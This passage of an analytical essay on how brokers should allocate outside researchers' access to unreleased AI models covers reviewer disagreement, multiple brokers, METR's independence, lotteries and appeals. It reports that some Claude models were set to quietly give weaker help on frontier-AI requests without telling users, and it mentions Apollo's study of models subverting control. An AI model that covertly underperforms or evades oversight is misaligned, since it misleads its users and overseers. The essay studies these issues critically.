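Random mistakes do little harm to a research agenda. Suppose a broker admits good proposals on some topic only 20% of the time, but decides each one independently. If five researchers apply, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the broker instead thinks the topic is pointless, it will probably reject all five.

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for their disagreements:

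| Reason | Share of disagreements | Likely to repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misread the proposal | 17% | No |
| The text was confusing, or it was unclear how well it answered the original question | 11% | No |
| Someone didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Only until someone points it out |
| Different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work | 23% | Yes |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Yes |
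| Other | 19% | Unclear |

About 44% of the disagreements came from expectations or values that a reviewer would bring to the next proposal on the same topic. A broker with permanent staff would therefore probably repeat many of its refusals. Rotating reviewers would help if the new ones didn't share the old ones' expectations.

### Which questions have another route

The third premise holds for only some questions. Anyone can study an open-weight model, and many interpretability researchers choose to. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without help from their developers. Its assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were all partnerships with the companies.

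Apollo could not have done its project at OpenAI without the company's cooperation. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards models for subverting control, and whether models try to do so when OpenAI uses them internally. Answering these questions requires training records, intermediate versions of the model and logs of its work inside OpenAI, none of which come with a downloaded model.

A researcher who is refused access to an unreleased model may be able to test it after its release. That is soon enough to study how language models store facts, but too late to help decide whether the company should release the model or to find out whether it is misbehaving inside the company before then. The third premise is therefore strongest for the questions that matter most to decisions about unreleased models.

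### One broker or three

The fourth premise, that other brokers would judge differently, affects how much a field would gain by splitting the same number of places among several brokers. Suppose 400 proposals compete for 100 places, and 100 of the proposals address a popular question while 50 address an unpopular one. A single broker admits 60% of the popular proposals and 2% of the unpopular ones.

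Now give three brokers a third of the places each. With all the places, they would have admitted an unpopular proposal 2%, 10% and 30% of the time. With a third of the places, each broker's chance of admitting it falls to a third as well. If every researcher applies to all three brokers, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one admits an unpopular proposal is

1 − (1 − 0.02/3)(1 − 0.10/3)(1 − 0.30/3) ≈ 0.14

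For a popular proposal, let the brokers' chances with all the places be 60%, 30% and 20%. The same formula gives about 33%.

| | Unpopular proposal gets in | Popular proposal gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One broker | 2% | 60% |
| Three brokers with different views | 14% | 33% |
| Three brokers who all judge like the first | 2% | 49% |

Having three brokers who judge alike does not help the unpopular question, and it hurts the popular one because the brokers sometimes admit the same proposal and waste a place. They could avoid this by telling one another which proposals they had admitted.

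Most of the gain for the unpopular question comes from the third broker. If that broker had held all the places, an unpopular proposal would have had a 30% chance, and dividing the places would have reduced it. A single broker picked at random from the three would admit it 14% of the time, about the same as all three together. Dividing the places therefore protects against picking a broker who dislikes the question. That protection is probably worth having, because most reviewers dislike an unpopular question, and a body that everyone has to accept is likely to share their opinion.

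A research agenda also depends more on whether anyone gets to study a question than on whether any one proposal is accepted. If ten people propose the unpopular question and each broker decides each proposal independently, at least one proposal is accepted 18% of the time with the original broker and 77% of the time with three different brokers. The popular question is almost certain to be studied in both cases. But if the brokers have fixed opinions, all ten proposals are accepted or rejected together, and the chance that anyone studies the unpopular question falls back to 2% with the original broker and 14% with the three.

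The popular question still loses 27 projects, because the gatekeeper accepts 33 of its 100 proposals rather than 60. If that question (for example, why a model has attacked a real system) is popular because it is urgent, slower progress on it could do more harm than neglecting the unpopular one.

### When one public body might be broader

Defenders of a common broker can reply that separate companies aren't as varied as three separate brokers. The companies compete, but they all have products to protect and, as Strauss and colleagues noted, lawsuits to fear. If every company refuses a question for these reasons, applying to five is no better than applying to one.

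A public body would have no such product, so it might approve a study of manipulation or privacy leaks that all the companies had turned down. This reply is strong if the body can require companies to accept the researchers it selects. If companies can refuse them, researchers would have to satisfy both the body and the company, and the range of questions could become narrower than it is now.

A public body could also develop preferences of its own. Its staff might favour problems that ministers worry about, or applicants from famous universities, which may do unusually narrow research. Its value as a gatekeeper depends on how far its priorities differ from the companies', because it would add little if it mostly admitted proposals they would have accepted anyway.

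### When several brokers are really one

Another reply is that several brokers might share so many people, funders and standards that they would make the same choices. METR already works on both sides of many of these arrangements. It works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a US government consortium and advises the European AI Office, according to METR. If three brokers asked METR what a good evaluation looks like, they could easily end up with the same standards.

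Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of their staff. In its report on frontier risk, METR disclosed only the non-public information that the companies had approved.

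The researchers who judged the TASTE proposals came from Constellation and from MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers. They belonged to the same small community but agreed only slightly more often than chance, which counts against the idea that brokers with similar backgrounds would always choose the same proposals. But the proposals fell within a few accepted areas, and the researchers might have agreed much more about which areas deserve attention. Nobody has tested this, though agreement about areas would affect the range of questions studied more than agreement about individual proposals.

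Shared funding could have a similar effect. METR takes no payment from companies for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to their models. It relies on donors and reports commitments of around $71 million in six months. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited proposals for evaluation projects and expected to give each one $200,000 to $5 million. Separate brokers that all depended on one such funder might avoid questions that the funder considered a waste of money.

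More brokers also mean more places where secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A serious leak from one small broker could lead companies to withdraw access from all of them, which would narrow the research far more than a single broker's preferences would.

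### Remedies inside one body

A single body could try to keep its own preferences from deciding everything. Two of the possible remedies are easy to compare with the earlier example of 100 places and 400 proposals:

| Arrangement | Unpopular proposal gets in | Popular proposal gets in |
|---|---|---|
| One broker, no remedy | 2% | 60% |
| Three brokers with different views | 14% | 33% |
| One broker, 10 places reserved for the unpopular question | 22% | 54% |
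| One broker, 20 places drawn by lot from the rejected proposals | 8% | 51% |
| All 100 places drawn by lot | 25% | 25% |

Reserving places lets in more of the unpopular proposals than dividing the places among three brokers, and it takes much less away from the popular question. But the broker has to know which question it is neglecting, and it may not recognise one it considers worthless. If the usual reviewers fill the reserved places, they may pick the proposals that most resemble the work they already like. Someone other than the broker and its usual reviewers should therefore choose both the topics and the people.

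A lottery doesn't require such knowledge. In the example, the broker fills 80 places as usual and draws the other 20 from the remaining 320 proposals, so each has about a 6% chance. Only about three of the 20 places go to the unpopular question, because a small share of the rejected proposals address it. A partial lottery limited to middling proposals would help that question even less, since reviewers who dislike it would seldom rate its proposals that highly. Drawing every place by lot would treat all questions equally but make no use of what the reviewers know.

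Appeals correct a different kind of mistake, where a reviewer misread the proposal or missed earlier work. Together, these explained about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE. Appealing to the same people is unlikely to change their opinion of a whole technique. A separate appeal panel could judge the technique differently, especially if it had a few places of its own to give away, because otherwise a successful appeal would have to take a place from somebody else.

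If a broker published how many proposals it had refused on each topic, and why, outsiders could notice patterns, such as the refusal of all twelve proposals on privacy leaks. A funder could then pay for that research on an open model, or the broker could reserve places for it. The full proposals should probably stay private, because rivals could copy them and some might describe ways to attack a model. Researchers could at least have the right to publish their own refusals, much as Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

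Openness about reasons matters more where methods are unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that people can't develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. Cotra was writing about evidence of risk, but much the same is true of access, because researchers can't show that a broker's reasons are wrong if the broker keeps them secret.

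The most thorough remedy would be for the broker to screen applications for security but not for topic. It would check who the applicants are, how they will protect the model, and whether the experiment could help someone do serious harm. The broker would no longer judge which questions are interesting, although it would still need a way to ration places if too many applicants passed.

Security restrictions are hard to separate from restrictions on research topics, however. A study of how a model's architecture affects its honesty may need the details that a company most wants to keep secret. Anthropic stated in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, that Claude Fable and Mythos would detect requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after protests in June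 2026 and promised to make the limits visible. Willison wanted the company to drop that category of refusal. A hidden limit is worse for research than an open refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know that the model's help was limited may publish a misleading result.

A broker could reduce this problem by fixing narrow security categories in advance, as Anthropic has done for METR's redactions, and letting an outside panel decide disputed cases. It could also let several selection panels choose the questions, each with its own members and its own share of the places. Researchers would pass one security check and could then apply to any panel. This would limit how many people handle secrets and give an unpopular question more than one chance, provided that the panels really differed and the companies had agreed to accept their choices.
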